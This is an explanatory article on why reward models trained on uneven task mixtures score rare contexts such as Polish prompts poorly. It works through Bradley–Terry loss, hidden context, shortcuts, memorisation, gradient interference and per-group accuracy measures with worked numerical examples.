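# Neglect of rare contexts in reward models trained on many tasks, and how to guard against it

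## What is a reward model, and what does neglect of a context mean?

A reward model is a machine-learning model that scores the behaviour of another system. In the training of chat assistants, it takes in a prompt and a response and returns a number. The higher the number, the more likely people are to pick that response over another. Developers use reward models because they have no formula for many of the qualities they want, such as tact in a refusal or pace in a story. They collect human judgements on a sample of responses, fit a reward model to those judgements, and then train the assistant to write responses that earn high scores. This procedure is called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF).

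Developers usually train one reward model for everything the assistant does, from debugging Python to answering questions in Korean, and some kinds of work appear far more often than others in the training data. The reward model can therefore score responses inaccurately on work that was rare in training while its overall accuracy stays high. The assistant then learns from wrong scores in those conversations, and developers who check only overall accuracy won't see the problem.

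### Preference pairs and the Bradley–Terry loss

Reward models are trained on preference pairs. Each pair consists of a prompt, two responses, and a label for the response that a judge liked better. *HelpSteer3-Preference* (Wang, Zeng and colleagues, 2025), from the chipmaker Nvidia, provides 40,476 such comparisons. Three to five people compared each pair on a scale from one response being much better to the other being much better. For the multilingual prompts, annotators had instructions to mark down a response in the wrong language. Suppose a user asks in Polish how to renew a passport. Response A explains it in Polish, response B gives the same advice in English, and the annotators choose A.

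To turn a language model into a reward model, developers add a small layer that converts the model's internal state at the end of a response into one number. Lambert, in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, derives the usual training loss from the Bradley–Terry model, a formula for paired comparisons from 1952. If response A has score a and response B has score b, the probability that a judge prefers A is

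P(A over B) = 1 / (1 + e^(b − a))

Equal scores give a probability of one half. The difference a − b is the log-odds that A wins, that is, the logarithm of P divided by 1 − P. The loss for a pair in which the judges chose A is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to their choice:

loss = −ln P(A over B) = ln(1 + e^(b − a))

In words, the loss is small when the chosen response has a clear lead and grows steadily as the rejected response pulls ahead.

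Early in training, the model might score the Polish answer 0.5 and the English answer 1.5. The judges chose the Polish answer, which is one point behind, so the model gives their choice a probability of 0.27 and the loss is 1.31. Training adjusts the model so that the Polish answer's score rises relative to the English one's. If the two scores are swapped, the probability is 0.73 and the loss is 0.31. Once the Polish answer leads by three points, the loss is only 0.05, and further training on this pair changes the model very little.

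The formula uses only the difference between the two scores, so, as Lambert points out, adding ten to both changes nothing. Both responses in a pair belong to the same prompt, so the loss doesn't determine how a score for a passport question compares with a score for a Python function. A reward model's mistakes therefore appear as wrong rankings of responses to the same prompt. The simplest measure is accuracy, the percentage of pairs in which the model ranks the two responses as the human judges did. Accuracy also works for generative reward models, a newer type that writes a critique and ends with a verdict.

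### Value functions

A reward model in RLHF typically scores a finished response, while a value function predicts how much reward is still to come from a given point if the system keeps behaving as it does now. For an assistant halfway through a proof, the value function estimates the reward the completed proof will earn.

Reward models learn from a fixed set of labelled comparisons, whereas value functions, Lambert explains, learn by regression on the system's own attempts, so the correct prediction changes whenever the system improves. Training then uses the advantage, which is the reward an attempt received minus the reward the value function predicted. If the value function predicted 0.6 and the attempt received 0.9, the advantage is +0.3, and training makes the steps that led to that reward more likely.

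A value function does harm when its predictions are too high or too low overall, whereas a reward model's errors matter only when they change the order in which it ranks attempts. For example, attempts at a rare kind of task might usually earn 0.1, while the value function predicts 0.6 because that is typical of all the other tasks. An attempt that earns 0.2 is good for that task, but its advantage is 0.2 − 0.6 = −0.4, so training discourages it.

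### Contexts, mixtures and averages

A context is the situation in which the judgement takes place: the task, the subject, the language, or the kind of user behind the prompt. If the data label the context, researchers can treat all examples with the same label as a group and report results for that group alone. *Group Robust Preference Optimization in Reward-free RLHF* (Ramesh, Hu and colleagues, 2024) allows for groups of people as well as tasks or topics.

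The task mixture is the list of tasks in the training data and each task's share of that data. The shares can be very uneven, as they are in the Nvidia dataset. In the table below, the counts for single languages are calculated from the percentages Wang and colleagues report for each subset.

| Context | Preference pairs | Share of all pairs |
|---|---|---|
| General | 18,638 | 46.0% |
| Code | 8,857 | 21.9% |
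| – Python | about 3,380 | 8.4% |
| – Bash | about 90 | 0.2% |
| Multilingual | 8,063 | 19.9% |
| – Chinese | about 2,430 | 6.0% |
| – Polish | about 180 | 0.4% |
| Science and mathematics (STEM) | 4,918 | 12.2% |

Whether a context counts as rare depends on how finely the data is divided. The "multilingual" category is a fifth of the data, so it is not rare, but it includes Polish, which has fewer than 200 pairs.

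The standard way to train on such a mixture is to choose the model with the lowest mean loss over all examples. Statisticians call this empirical risk minimisation; average training is a plainer name. Adding up the examples group by group gives the same mean in another form:

mean loss = q₁L₁ + q₂L₂ + … + qₖLₖ

Each L is the mean loss within one group and each q is that group's share, so the shares sum to one. *RM-OPD* (Su, Pan and colleagues, 2026) writes the objective for a generative reward model in the same way, as a weighted sum over mathematics, code and safety. The shares need not match anyone's idea of how important a group is, and can even depend on how the training data is counted. For InstructGPT, an early model trained with RLHF, people ranked between four and nine responses to each prompt. Four responses make 6 pairs and nine make 36, so the team divided each prompt's loss by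 its number of pairs to stop some prompts from counting six times as much as others.

Suppose a reward model ranks 90% of pairs correctly in the common contexts but only 20% in a context with a 2% share. Its overall accuracy is 0.98 × 90% + 0.02 × 20% = 88.6%, which is 1.4 points lower than if the rare context had matched the rest. A rise from 90% to 91.4% in the common contexts would hide this drop completely. Yet 20% is much worse than tossing a coin, because the model gives the worse response the higher score four times out of five. An assistant trained on these scores would learn to give bad answers in that context. If the rare context had a 0.4% share, like Polish in the table, the same failure would lower overall accuracy by 0.3 points.

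A capable reward model can still score below 50% on some groups. Ramesh and colleagues consider groups that see the same prompts and prefer opposite responses. If 98% of users want a short answer, 2% want a long one, and nothing in the prompt distinguishes them, the model with the lowest mean loss scores short answers higher and gets most of the smaller group's pairs wrong. Ramesh and colleagues' method adds a description of the group to the prompt, so the model can score responses differently for each group.

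### When low accuracy is neglect

Suppose a reward model reaches 70% in two contexts. In the first, a model of the same size and design that concentrated on that context would reach 92%. In the second it would reach 71%, because the people who labelled the data could hardly agree among themselves. Only the first context is a case of neglect. A definition that separates the two is

neglect of a context = the model's loss there − the lowest loss that a model of the same kind could reach there

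We can state the same gap in points of accuracy. Agarwal and Zhang (2022) use this gap in *Minimax Regret Optimization for Robust Machine Learning under Distribution Shift*, where they call it regret, or excess risk.

The subtraction matters because some loss is unavoidable. If 60 of 100 judges prefer response A and 40 prefer B, the best possible model gives A a probability of 0.6. It agrees with a randomly chosen judge 60% of the time, and its mean loss is 0.67. A model that gave every response the same score would have a loss of 0.69. If 95 of 100 judges prefer the same response, the lowest possible mean loss is 0.20. A model can therefore have very different losses in two contexts even if it is perfect in both.

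Preference data contain such contexts. *Skywork-Reward-V2* (2025), a project on large-scale curation of preference data, found prompts for which people without expert knowledge could not easily tell which response was better, and concluded that some preferences are "inherently ill-defined or non-universal". In the Nvidia data, agreement between annotators (a weighted kappa, where 1 is perfect) was 0.857 for the multilingual pairs and between 0.894 and 0.897 for the other three subsets. These figures overstate the original agreement, because Wang and colleagues had already dropped outlying votes and the pairs with the widest disagreement. The multilingual annotators came from a separate company and gave more hedged verdicts, so the lower agreement may be due as much to the annotators as to the languages.

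Chen, Johansson and Sontag (2018), in *Why Is My Classifier Discriminatory?*, split a group's error into noise, bias and variance. Noise is the error that would remain even with the best possible prediction from the available information. Bias is the error from a model that is systematically off, for instance because it is too rigid to fit the group. Variance is the error from learning on one particular sample, and it is typically larger when the sample is small. More examples from the group can reduce variance but not noise. If two groups differ in noise, no model can equalise their error rates without extra information or a deliberate loss of accuracy somewhere. Neglect, as defined above, excludes noise and any bias that a model devoted to the group would share.

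A small example from Agarwal and Zhang shows how raw loss can point to the wrong context. The task is to guess a number, and the loss is the squared error. In a quiet context the number is always 0.1. In a noisy one it is 0 or 1 with equal chance. The only available guesses are 0.3 and 0.6.

| Guess | Loss, quiet context | Loss, noisy context | Largest loss | Largest gap to the better guess |
|---|---|---|---|---|
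| 0.3 | 0.04 | 0.29 | 0.29 | 0.03 |
| 0.6 | 0.25 | 0.26 | 0.26 | 0.21 |

Minimizing the largest loss leads to choosing 0.6. That choice lowers the loss by 0.03 in the noisy context, where 0.25 of the loss cannot be reduced, and raises it by 0.21 in the quiet context.

The same thing happens in real training runs. Chen, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Robust Domain-Mixture Scheduling for Multi-Teacher On-Policy Distillation*, trained a small language model to imitate three expert models and divided the training among subjects by raw loss. Code, where the loss was naturally large, ended up with the entire training budget. Instruction following had fallen furthest below its own best level but received almost no protection.

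### Finding the yardstick

The awkward term in the definition is the lowest reachable loss, which nobody knows in advance. A common stand-in is a specialist: a model of the same kind that trains on one group only. Su and colleagues use specialists in this way, and one of their experiments shows a gap where accuracy alone would raise no alarm. A 7-billion-parameter reward model that trained on mathematics reached 96.4% on the mathematics part of RewardBench, a standard test for reward models. When they added code and then safety to the mixture, its accuracy on mathematics fell to 92.6%. Safety ended at 82.2%, more than ten points lower, but that was the highest safety score in the series. Mathematics was not a rare context here, so a gap of this kind does not have to come from a small share. (Why mixtures produce such gaps is a separate matter.)

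A specialist's performance can also underestimate what is possible in a context, because the specialist learns nothing from the other tasks. For a context with 180 pairs, those tasks may provide most of what there is to learn. *Maco-RL* (2026) compared one agent trained on three kinds of task, including software repair and work in a computer terminal, with three specialists. The mixed agent averaged 68.4% across the three benchmarks and the specialists 64.3%, with similar computing time. These were agents, not reward models, but a mixed reward model that matches its specialist may likewise fall short of what is possible. The true gap cannot be negative, so a negative estimate means that the specialist's performance was too low to serve as the standard.

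The gap is also not enough by itself to choose between models. Agarwal and Zhang give a case with three candidates and two contexts. Model A has a loss of 0 in the first context and 1 in the second. Nobody would use it, but it sets the baseline for measuring the gap in the first context. Model B has losses of 0.5 and 0.9, while model C has a loss of slightly more than 0.5 in the first context and 0.4 in the second. Judged by the largest gap, B is slightly better than C, although C is nearly as good in the first context and far better in the second. It makes sense to look at both the gap and the raw loss.

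### Rare and absent contexts

A rare context makes up a small share of the training data, and an absent context does not appear in it at all. *Change is Hard* (2023), a study of how models perform when the make-up of their data shifts, treats an attribute that is under-represented in training as a different problem from one that is missing from training and appears only at test time. In the multilingual part of the Nvidia data, which covers 13 languages, Polish is rare, while Hindi and Arabic are absent.

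Rare responses are a separate issue from rare contexts. Work on the "high-reward tail", such as *Chasing the Tail* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026), concerns excellent responses, which can be scarce even when the prompt is common.

A context that is absent from the preference data has a share q of zero in the mean loss. The reward model may still do passably there, because its underlying language model was usually already trained on Hindi and Arabic text. But the preference data contain no pairs from which to measure the loss for that context, so increasing its weight has no effect. Reweighting can affect a context that has some pairs, such as the 180 in Polish.

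## Why does training on a mixture favour common contexts?

A context that makes up 2% of the training mixture gets 2% of the weight in the mean loss, but this low weight leads to neglect only when there is a further cause. If one model could reach the lowest possible loss in every context at once, it would also have the lowest possible mean loss, whatever each context's share, and training on the mean would lead towards it. The rare context may have too few examples, or it may conflict with a common context that the model cannot tell apart from it. A shortcut may work so well in common contexts that the model never learns anything better, or each training step for the common contexts may undo some of the progress on the rare one. More data, a larger model and reweighting the contexts each help with some of these causes but not others.

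### Too few examples

Take a training set of 100,000 preference pairs, 98,000 from a common context and 2,000 from a rare one. Suppose the two have nothing in common, so that the model needs separate parameters for each, and suppose each needs 200. When a model fits d parameters to n examples by minimising a log loss, such as the Bradley–Terry loss, its expected loss on new examples exceeds the lowest reachable loss by about

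excess loss ≈ d / (2n)

*An improper estimator with optimal excess risk in misspecified density estimation* (Mourtada and Gaïffas, 2019) gives the classical result that, when the number of training examples n is large, each estimated parameter adds about 1/(2n) to the loss. This is because the error in each parameter shrinks in proportion to 1/√n, and the loss near its minimum grows with the square of the error.

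The common context therefore has an excess loss of 200/196,000, or about 0.001, and the rare one has 200/4,000, or 0.05. If 80% of judges prefer response A in a pair, a model that puts the probability of that preference at 0.78 has an excess loss of about 0.001 on the pair, while a model that puts it at 0.66 has an excess loss of about 0.05.

The mean loss barely reflects the difference between the two contexts, because it weights each context's gap by its share of the data. A context with share q of the N pairs has a gap of d/(2qN), so it adds q × d/(2qN) = d/(2N) to the mean, whatever its share. Each context therefore adds 0.001, although the gap is 49 times as large in the rare one.

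The direct remedy is to collect more data from the rare context, since doubling its pairs halves the gap. Doubling the whole dataset at the same shares also halves the gap, but it remains 49 times as large as the common context's. Changing the weights on the two contexts has no effect here, because the rare context has its own parameters, and multiplying a loss by a constant does not move its minimum. If the two contexts instead shared all 200 parameters and agreed on their values, the rare one would benefit from all 100,000 pairs. Giving extra weight to its 2,000 pairs would then make the result worse, because it would depend more heavily on a small sample.

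A larger model can make the problem worse by raising d. But d counts only the parameters that must be learned from the preference data, and a model that learned good features in its earlier training on text may have few of these. Nobody can measure d directly in a neural network, so the figure of 200 is just an illustration.

The formula also has limits, which matter most for rare contexts. If no setting of the parameters reproduces the judges' true preferences, Mourtada and Gaïffas replace d with an effective dimension that can be arbitrarily large. The formula also requires n to be large compared with d. With 200 parameters and the roughly 180 Polish pairs in the Nvidia data, it would give an excess of 0.56, but it no longer applies, because a linear model with more parameters than pairs can usually rank every training pair correctly. The model can then keep lowering the training loss by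 scaling up all its scores, so no finite setting is best.

*Finite-sample performance of the maximum likelihood estimator in logistic regression* (Chardon, Lerasle and Mourtada, 2024) analyses when this happens. It is more likely when the model has many parameters or the labels are clear-cut. Clear-cut labels make it easier to learn which response should win but harder to learn by how much, and the model becomes overconfident. In a context with little data where judges nearly always agree, a reward model may therefore have good accuracy but a poor loss.

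### Contexts that disagree

More examples do not help when two contexts need opposite values of the same parameter. Suppose judges prefer the longer of two answers 80% of the time in context A, which makes up 98% of the pairs, but only 20% of the time in context B, which makes up the other 2%. The reward model has a single parameter w, the number of points by which the longer answer outscores the shorter one, so it gives the longer answer a probability of 1 / (1 + e^(−w)) of being preferred.

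Across the mixture, the longer answer wins 0.98 × 80% + 0.02 × 20% = 78.8% of the time. The mean loss is lowest when the model's predicted probability that the longer answer wins equals 78.8%, which gives w = ln(0.788 / 0.212) = 1.31. Training on A alone would give 1.39, and on B alone −1.39.

| | Context A | Context B | Whole mixture |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy with one shared w | 80% | 20% | 78.8% |
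| Best possible accuracy | 80% | 80% | 80% |
| Loss with one shared w | 0.501 | 1.289 | 0.517 |
| Lowest possible loss | 0.500 | 0.500 | 0.500 |

Perfect treatment of B would raise overall accuracy by only 1.2 points.

During training, w settles at 1.31 because the total pushes from A and B cancel there. Each pair pushes w by the difference between the judges' choice and the model's predicted probability. In A, the average push is 0.8 − 0.788 = 0.012 upwards. In B, it is 0.588 downwards, which is 49 times as strong, but A has 49 times as many pairs.

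Ten times as much data at the same shares would only make the estimate of w, 1.31, more precise. Weighting the contexts differently would move w within the range from −1.39 to 1.39, but with one parameter the longer answer scores either always higher or always lower, so accuracy in one of the contexts must be 20%. More capacity solves the problem if the prompt reveals the context. A model with a separate length parameter for each context would learn 1.39 and −1.39 and reach 80% accuracy in both.

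If nothing in the prompt reveals the context, giving the reward model more capacity doesn't help. Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, use the term hidden context for information that affects the judges' choices but that the reward model never receives. They prove that Bradley–Terry training then produces a model that ranks responses by Borda count, a voting rule, assuming unlimited comparisons between randomly chosen responses and a model that can assign any score to any response. A response's Borda count is its probability of beating an alternative, averaged over the alternatives and over everyone who gave feedback.

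Their example is a chatbot that helps students apply to college. Most of its customers come from high-income families and prefer answers that leave out the Pell Grant, an American aid programme for low-income students. Training on their feedback makes the chatbot mention the grant less often, which helps the majority slightly and harms poorer students a great deal. The size of that harm doesn't affect the scores, because the comparisons record only which answer each user preferred. Suppose 80% of users gain one point when the answer omits the grant, and 20% lose ten. Omitting it lowers the average outcome by 0.2 × 10 − 0.8 × 1 = 1.2 points per user, but it wins the comparisons by 80 to 20 and so gets the higher score.

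Siththaranjan and colleagues show that regression on numerical ratings instead converges on the average utility, so a small group's strong preference counts for more than a weak one. Value functions also learn by regression, but an average over all tasks can still be far too high for a rare task, as in the earlier example of a task that usually earns 0.1.

The Borda result describes a limit that real training does not reach. *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (2026) points out that an actual reward model has only a sparse sample of comparisons and must use one function to generalise across many prompts, which obscures the Borda rule. Hidden context is still common, because it need not involve different kinds of people. One widely used dataset from the AI company Anthropic combines pairs in which raters chose the more helpful response with pairs in which they chose the less harmful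 one. A model trained on both together has no information about which instruction the rater had. If that information were collected, a model with enough capacity would be able to solve the problem.

### Shortcuts

A reward model can also ignore a context that the prompt states outright. In *Information-Theoretic Reward Decomposition for Generalizable RLHF*, Mao, Xu and colleagues (2025) set up such a case with a one-billion-parameter model. They took preference pairs from a public dataset and added copies with the winner and loser swapped. They also added an instruction to the prompt of each copy. If the original winner was the longer response, the instruction was to make the response as short as possible, and otherwise to make it as long as possible. The right answer therefore depended on an explicit instruction.

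Standard training produced a model whose scores depended mainly on the response, and the model came to favour responses that had lost in the original data. Its average accuracy on RewardBench was 46.4%, compared with 52.0% for a model trained only on the original pairs.

The Bradley–Terry loss allows a reward model to neglect the prompt because most pairs of responses appear in the data with only one prompt. The model can lower the loss by widening the gap between the two responses' scores without using the prompt, and no other example contradicts it. Mao and colleagues tested an existing eight-billion-parameter reward model for this by replacing the prompts with others from the same dataset. The gaps between scores still centred on their original values, although the responses now answered the wrong questions.

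They also built a dataset close to the length example above, in which the longer response won in 80% of pairs and the shorter one in 20%. The model quickly learned to favour longer responses. As it did, the part of the score that ignores the prompt increasingly favoured the losing response in the minority of pairs. Mao and colleagues then postponed training on pairs where this part of the score already strongly favoured the winner. Average accuracy on RewardBench rose from 50.6% to 55.8%. On the dataset with the added instructions, the same method raised it from 46.4% to 51.6%, regaining nearly all the accuracy lost when the instructions were added.

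Reward models are more likely to neglect the prompt when they are trained on data in which it hardly matters. If one answer is coherent and the other is gibberish, a model can pick the better one without knowing the question. Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) found in *DARM* that training on such pairs causes this neglect and lowers accuracy. Their remedy adds a term to the training objective that rewards conditional mutual information between the prompt and the score. This measures how much the prompt reveals about the score once the response is known, and it is zero for a model that ignores prompts. Models trained this way scored responses more accurately than strong baselines, both on data like the training set and on different data. The added term ensures that scores vary with the prompt, but whether they vary in the right direction still depends on the preference pairs.

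A shortcut is usually a rule that works in common contexts but can fail in rare ones. A reward model that has learned "longer is better" from 98% of its data already has a low mean loss, so learning where the rule fails would reduce the loss only slightly.

*DynaCF* (Liu, Miao and colleagues, 2026) measured how far models trained on the Nvidia preference data rely on such cues. It used RM-Bench, a test of reward models that includes easy pairs and hard pairs, where surface features such as formatting are a poor guide on the hard ones. A four-billion-parameter model scored 91.3% on the easy pairs and 41.3% on the hard ones, while an eight-billion-parameter model scored 90.3% and 49.8%. The larger model was still no better than chance on the hard pairs, and its size may not explain all of the improvement, because it also trained on longer inputs.

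Liu, Miao and colleagues adjust each pair's weight during training. Their method rewrites the winning response to remove surface features while keeping the content, then measures how much the current model's preference shifts. The larger the shift, the less the pair counts in the next update. Accuracy on the hard pairs rose to 50.0% for the smaller model and 54.4% for the larger one, with almost no change on the easy pairs. When they instead computed the weights once before training and kept them fixed, the smaller model's accuracy on the hard pairs fell to 38.5%, below ordinary training, because a model that has not yet learned a shortcut can't be used to identify the pairs that will teach it one.

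Adding more training pairs in the same proportions would leave a shortcut as useful as before. Pairs that contradict the shortcut can help, but only if the model learns a general exception from them instead of memorising each one.

### Memorisation

There is a good argument that a model must memorise some training examples to do well in rare contexts. *Does Learning Require Memorization?* (Feldman, 2019) models data as a mixture of many small subpopulations, most of them rare. Suppose a training set of n examples contains just one from some subpopulation, and its label cannot be inferred from the rest of the data. The subpopulation might make up about one in n of all cases, in which case fitting that example improves the model's predictions for the whole subpopulation. Or it might be so rare that it never comes up again, in which case fitting the example is useless. The training data do not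 show which is true, so a model can only get the improvement in the first case by also memorising some useless outliers.

Feldman calculates that, in a typical long-tailed distribution with 50,000 subpopulations and n = 50,000 examples, failing to fit an example that is the only one from its subpopulation adds at least about 0.47/n to a model's expected error. A learner that fits none of these examples ends up about seven percentage points worse than the best possible one. The loss falls on rare subpopulations because common ones have other examples to learn from. Any technique that limits memorisation, such as compressing a model, would therefore reduce accuracy more for small groups.

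Feldman and Zhang (2020), in *What Neural Networks Memorize and Why*, tested the idea on image classifiers. They trained thousands of models on random subsets of the data and compared how often models labelled an image correctly with and without that image in their training data. For about 32% of the training images in ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, the difference was at least 30 percentage points. Removing those images lowered test accuracy by about 3.4 percentage points, while removing an equally large random set lowered it by about 2.6. They also found 1,462 test images whose accuracy depended strongly on memorised training images, including 1,298 that depended on a single training image.

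Reward models memorise too, but apparently not in this helpful way. Verhoeven, Mishra and Shutova (2026), in *What do Reward Models Memorize?*, applied a similar measure, counterfactual memorisation, to two sets of human preferences:

memorisation of a pair = mean probability of the judge's choice when the pair is in the training set − mean probability when it is held out

If models give the judge's choice a probability of 0.9 after training on a pair and 0.3 without training on it, the pair's memorisation is 0.6. If the figures are 0.9 and 0.85, memorisation is only 0.05, because the models can predict the choice almost as well from what they learned on other pairs.

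The first dataset, PRISM, has 57,900 pairs with responses from 21 chat models. The second, COMMUNITY, has 137,000 pairs with responses from one model. For each dataset, Verhoeven and colleagues trained a one-billion-parameter reward model 25 times on different subsets. Each user's pairs were in 20 of the subsets and absent from the other five. They then described the responses with 84 features, such as length, politeness and refusal, added information about users and chat models, and examined which features predicted memorisation.

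The strongest pattern involved pairs in which people had a clear preference. Training on such a pair made the model much more confident about it, but the models were hardly better at recognising clear preferences in pairs they had not seen. Verhoeven and colleagues call this a misallocation, since a good reward model would learn general rules for the obvious cases and save memorisation for the difficult ones. The training method may have contributed in PRISM, because the loss included an extra term based on how strongly each user preferred the winner. But the pattern also appeared in COMMUNITY, which had no such term.

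The models also memorised incidental details of how the data were collected. In PRISM, the most important predictor was which chat model wrote a response. In COMMUNITY, performance on unseen pairs was much worse for users with no more than a secondary education, about 14% of all users. These users stood out because nearly all of them had joined in a second round of recruitment. Their English and choice of topics did not differ noticeably from those of other users.

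For unseen pairs, the models relied on simple rules, favouring long responses and responses that complied with the request. They memorised the exceptions. When people had preferred a short answer, a refusal or, in PRISM, a response in a language other than English, the models tended to get the pair right only after training on it.

That last finding fits Feldman's theory in that the models did memorise unusual cases. But memorisation helps a rare subpopulation only if fitting one example also improves predictions for others like it, a condition Feldman calls coupling. Each training set in the experiment contained about 80% of the users, so it must have included other cases in which a short answer won, yet these evidently did little to improve predictions for the held-out cases. Noisy labels may be part of the reason. In Feldman's account, the benefit of fitting an example is proportional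 to the probability that its label is right minus the probability that it is wrong. If a preference label has a 60% chance of being right, this difference is 0.2, so fitting the example brings only a fifth of the benefit it would with a noiseless label.

Verhoeven and colleagues repeated the PRISM experiment with a larger model of three billion parameters and found slightly more memorisation and little improvement on unseen pairs. Longer training did not help either. Between one pass through the data and three, accuracy on unseen pairs fell from 65% to 63% in PRISM and from 72% to 69% in COMMUNITY. The evidence is limited because five held-out runs per pair give noisy estimates, the features explained only 39% of the variation in memorisation in PRISM and about a third in COMMUNITY, and the results are correlations. They still suggest that the capacity to memorise rare pairs is not enough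 for a model to learn a rare context.

### Interference between contexts

Even when a model could eventually learn every context, training for one can set back another along the way. Each training step moves the parameters in the direction that lowers the mean loss fastest. Write g for the gradient of a context's loss, which is the direction in which that loss rises fastest, and q for the context's share. A step of size η changes the parameters by −η(q₁g₁ + q₂g₂ + … + qₖgₖ). If the step is small, the change in the loss of context e is approximately the inner product of its own gradient with this movement:

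ΔLₑ ≈ −η [ qₑ‖gₑ‖² + the sum over all other contexts d of q_d⟨gₑ, g_d⟩ ]

Su and colleagues use this equation to explain why reward models trained on several domains perform worse than specialist models. The first term comes from the context's own examples and always lowers its loss. The other terms come from the rest of the mixture. The inner product ⟨gₑ, g_d⟩ is the product of the two gradients' lengths and the cosine of the angle between them. It is positive when training on the two contexts would change the model in similar ways, and negative when the changes would oppose each other.

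With the earlier shares of 98% for A and 2% for B, and both gradients of length 1, B's loss changes by −η(0.02 + 0.98c) and A's by −η(0.98 + 0.02c), where c is the cosine of the angle between the gradients. B's loss rises when c falls below −0.0204, an angle of just over 91 degrees, so even slight conflict between the gradients harms the rare context. A's loss does not rise even when the gradients point in opposite directions.

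The same arithmetic can help the rare context. At c = 0.5, B's loss falls at a rate of 0.51η, and 96% of that progress comes from examples of A. At c = 0, the contexts do not affect each other, and B improves only 2% as fast as it would if training used its examples alone. The model will eventually learn B, but developers may stop training long before then because the average loss has levelled off.

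In the length example, suppose w starts at 0, so the model gives both answers a probability of one half. The gradients in the two contexts are then equal and opposite, at −0.3 in A and +0.3 in B. With η = 0.1, one step raises w by about 0.029, which lowers A's loss by about 0.0086 and raises B's by the same amount. Further steps keep raising B's loss until w reaches 1.31, where the weighted gradients cancel.

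In Su and colleagues' experiments, training on one domain lowered accuracy in a second and raised it in a third. Their seven-billion-parameter model started with an accuracy of 71.9% on the safety part of RewardBench. This fell to 68.9% after training on mathematics alone, and to 68.0% with code added to the mixture. Training included no safety examples at that point, so the first term in the equation was zero and any first-order change had to come from the other domains. Accuracy on code, by contrast, rose from 86.8% to 91.6% when the model trained only on mathematics. These figures fit the equation but do not prove that conflicting gradients were responsible, because the equation describes losses after one small step and the experiment measured accuracy after a full training run. Su and colleagues also suspect a second cause, namely that the training signal depended only on the final verdict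 and gave no guidance on the reasoning before it.

More data in the same proportions gives a more precise estimate of the same gradients, so it does not remove the conflict. A larger model can help if the prompts distinguish the contexts, because it has room to handle them with different parameters, which brings the inner product of their gradients closer to zero. Reweighting the losses changes the contexts' shares in the equation. With equal shares and gradients of equal length, B's loss would no longer rise at any angle between the gradients, but A would progress more slowly unless the gradients pointed the same way. In reinforcement learning, an agent generates its own training data, so a task on which it makes no progress may stop producing useful examples, an effect known as ray interference.

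## How is performance on a rare context measured?

Developers can find a neglected context only by scoring the reward model on each context separately. This gives one accuracy per context, and because there may be dozens of contexts, developers usually summarize the accuracies in a single number. Three such numbers are in use, and the choice among them can change which model ranks higher.

### Three summary numbers

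Worst-group accuracy is a model's accuracy on the group where it is least accurate. A model that reaches 90%, 84% and 61% on three groups has a worst-group accuracy of 61%. The measure comes from research on image and text classifiers. *Simple data balancing achieves competitive worst-group-accuracy* (Idrissi, Arjovsky and colleagues, 2021) applies it to celebrity photographs, where the task is to recognise blond hair. Only 1,387 of the 162,770 photographs, less than 1%, show a blond man. A model's average accuracy can be much higher than its worst-group accuracy. *Bulk-Calibrated Credal Ambiguity Sets* (2026) reports a model with a mean accuracy of 89.9% and a worst-group accuracy of 18.5%.

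The best-to-worst gap is the highest group accuracy minus the lowest. The specialist gap, the estimate of neglect described earlier, is a specialist's accuracy on a group minus the mixed model's. The largest specialist gap across groups can summarize neglect for the whole model. In this invented example, the three measures conflict.

| | Specialists | Model 1 | Model 2 | Model 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
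| English questions | 90% | 90% | 84% | 72% |
| Polish questions | 88% | 72% | 84% | 72% |
| Short stories | 70% | 69% | 68% | 70% |
| Worst-group accuracy | | 69% | 68% | 70% |
| Best-to-worst gap | | 21 points | 16 points | 2 points |
| Largest specialist gap | | 16 points | 6 points | 18 points |

Worst-group accuracy ranks Model 3 first and Model 2 last. Here it depends entirely on short stories, where readers disagree so much that even a specialist reaches only 70%, so it doesn't reflect the 16 points that Model 1 loses in Polish. The best-to-worst gap is also smallest for Model 3, which is mediocre at everything. A model can always narrow this gap by getting worse at its best group.

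Model 2 does better on the specialist gap, and most developers would probably prefer that model. But this gap can understate neglect, because a specialist for a rare context has few pairs to learn from.

*ShakyPrepend* (Zhang, Hsu and Balakrishnan, 2026) studies a formal version of the specialist gap. The goal is a single model whose loss in every group is within a small allowance of the best loss that any model from a given set achieves there. The algorithm repeatedly finds a group where the current model lags and replaces its predictions for that group. The guaranteed allowance is inversely proportional to the group's share of the data, so it is five times larger for a context with a 0.4% share than for one with 2%.

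All three measures depend on which groups someone chose to label. A "multilingual" group that scores 85% overall can include Polish at 60%. *Consequential Behaviour and Representational Fairness in the Validation of Synthetic Research* (2026) is about language models that stand in for survey respondents. It recommends defining subgroups before testing, based on the decision the results will be used to make, and reporting the worst group's result beside the average.

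Value functions need a different measure because they predict amounts of reward instead of ranking responses. Developers can take all attempts in one context and subtract the mean reward received from the mean reward predicted. For the rare task that usually earns 0.1 while the value function predicts 0.6, the difference is 0.5. Averaging over all tasks could hide this error, because errors in opposite directions may cancel out. The test needs no extra annotators, since the reward for each attempt is already recorded.

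### Sampling error in a small group

A measured accuracy is an estimate from a sample of test pairs. If the accuracy is p and the group has n pairs, then

standard error = √( p(1 − p) / n )

Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, recommends reporting the standard error beside every score. A 95% interval extends 1.96 standard errors above and below the score. At 80% accuracy on 50 pairs, the standard error is 5.7 points, so the interval is about plus or minus 11 points, from 69% to 91%. Halving its width takes four times as many pairs, and narrowing it to plus or minus 3 points takes about 680 pairs.

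Published tests of reward models often have few test pairs in each domain. In *DualEval* (2026), the better of two reward models agreed with human judges on 71.5% of 200 miscellaneous pairs, 73.9% of 195 coding pairs and 74.2% of 376 general pairs. The margins of error are four to six points, so these figures are too imprecise to show which domain is the model's weakest.

The standard formula for a confidence interval becomes unreliable when a group is very small. Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, simulated thousands of evaluations in which they knew the true accuracy. With 100 questions, the formula's 95% intervals contained the true accuracy only 92.5% of the time, and smaller samples gave worse results. If a model answers every question correctly, the formula gives an interval of zero width, as if the model's accuracy were certain. Bowyer and colleagues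 recommend a Bayesian interval or the Wilson interval, which standard software includes. For 40 correct answers out of 50, the Wilson interval runs from 67% to 89%, and for 50 out of 50 it runs from 93% to 100%.

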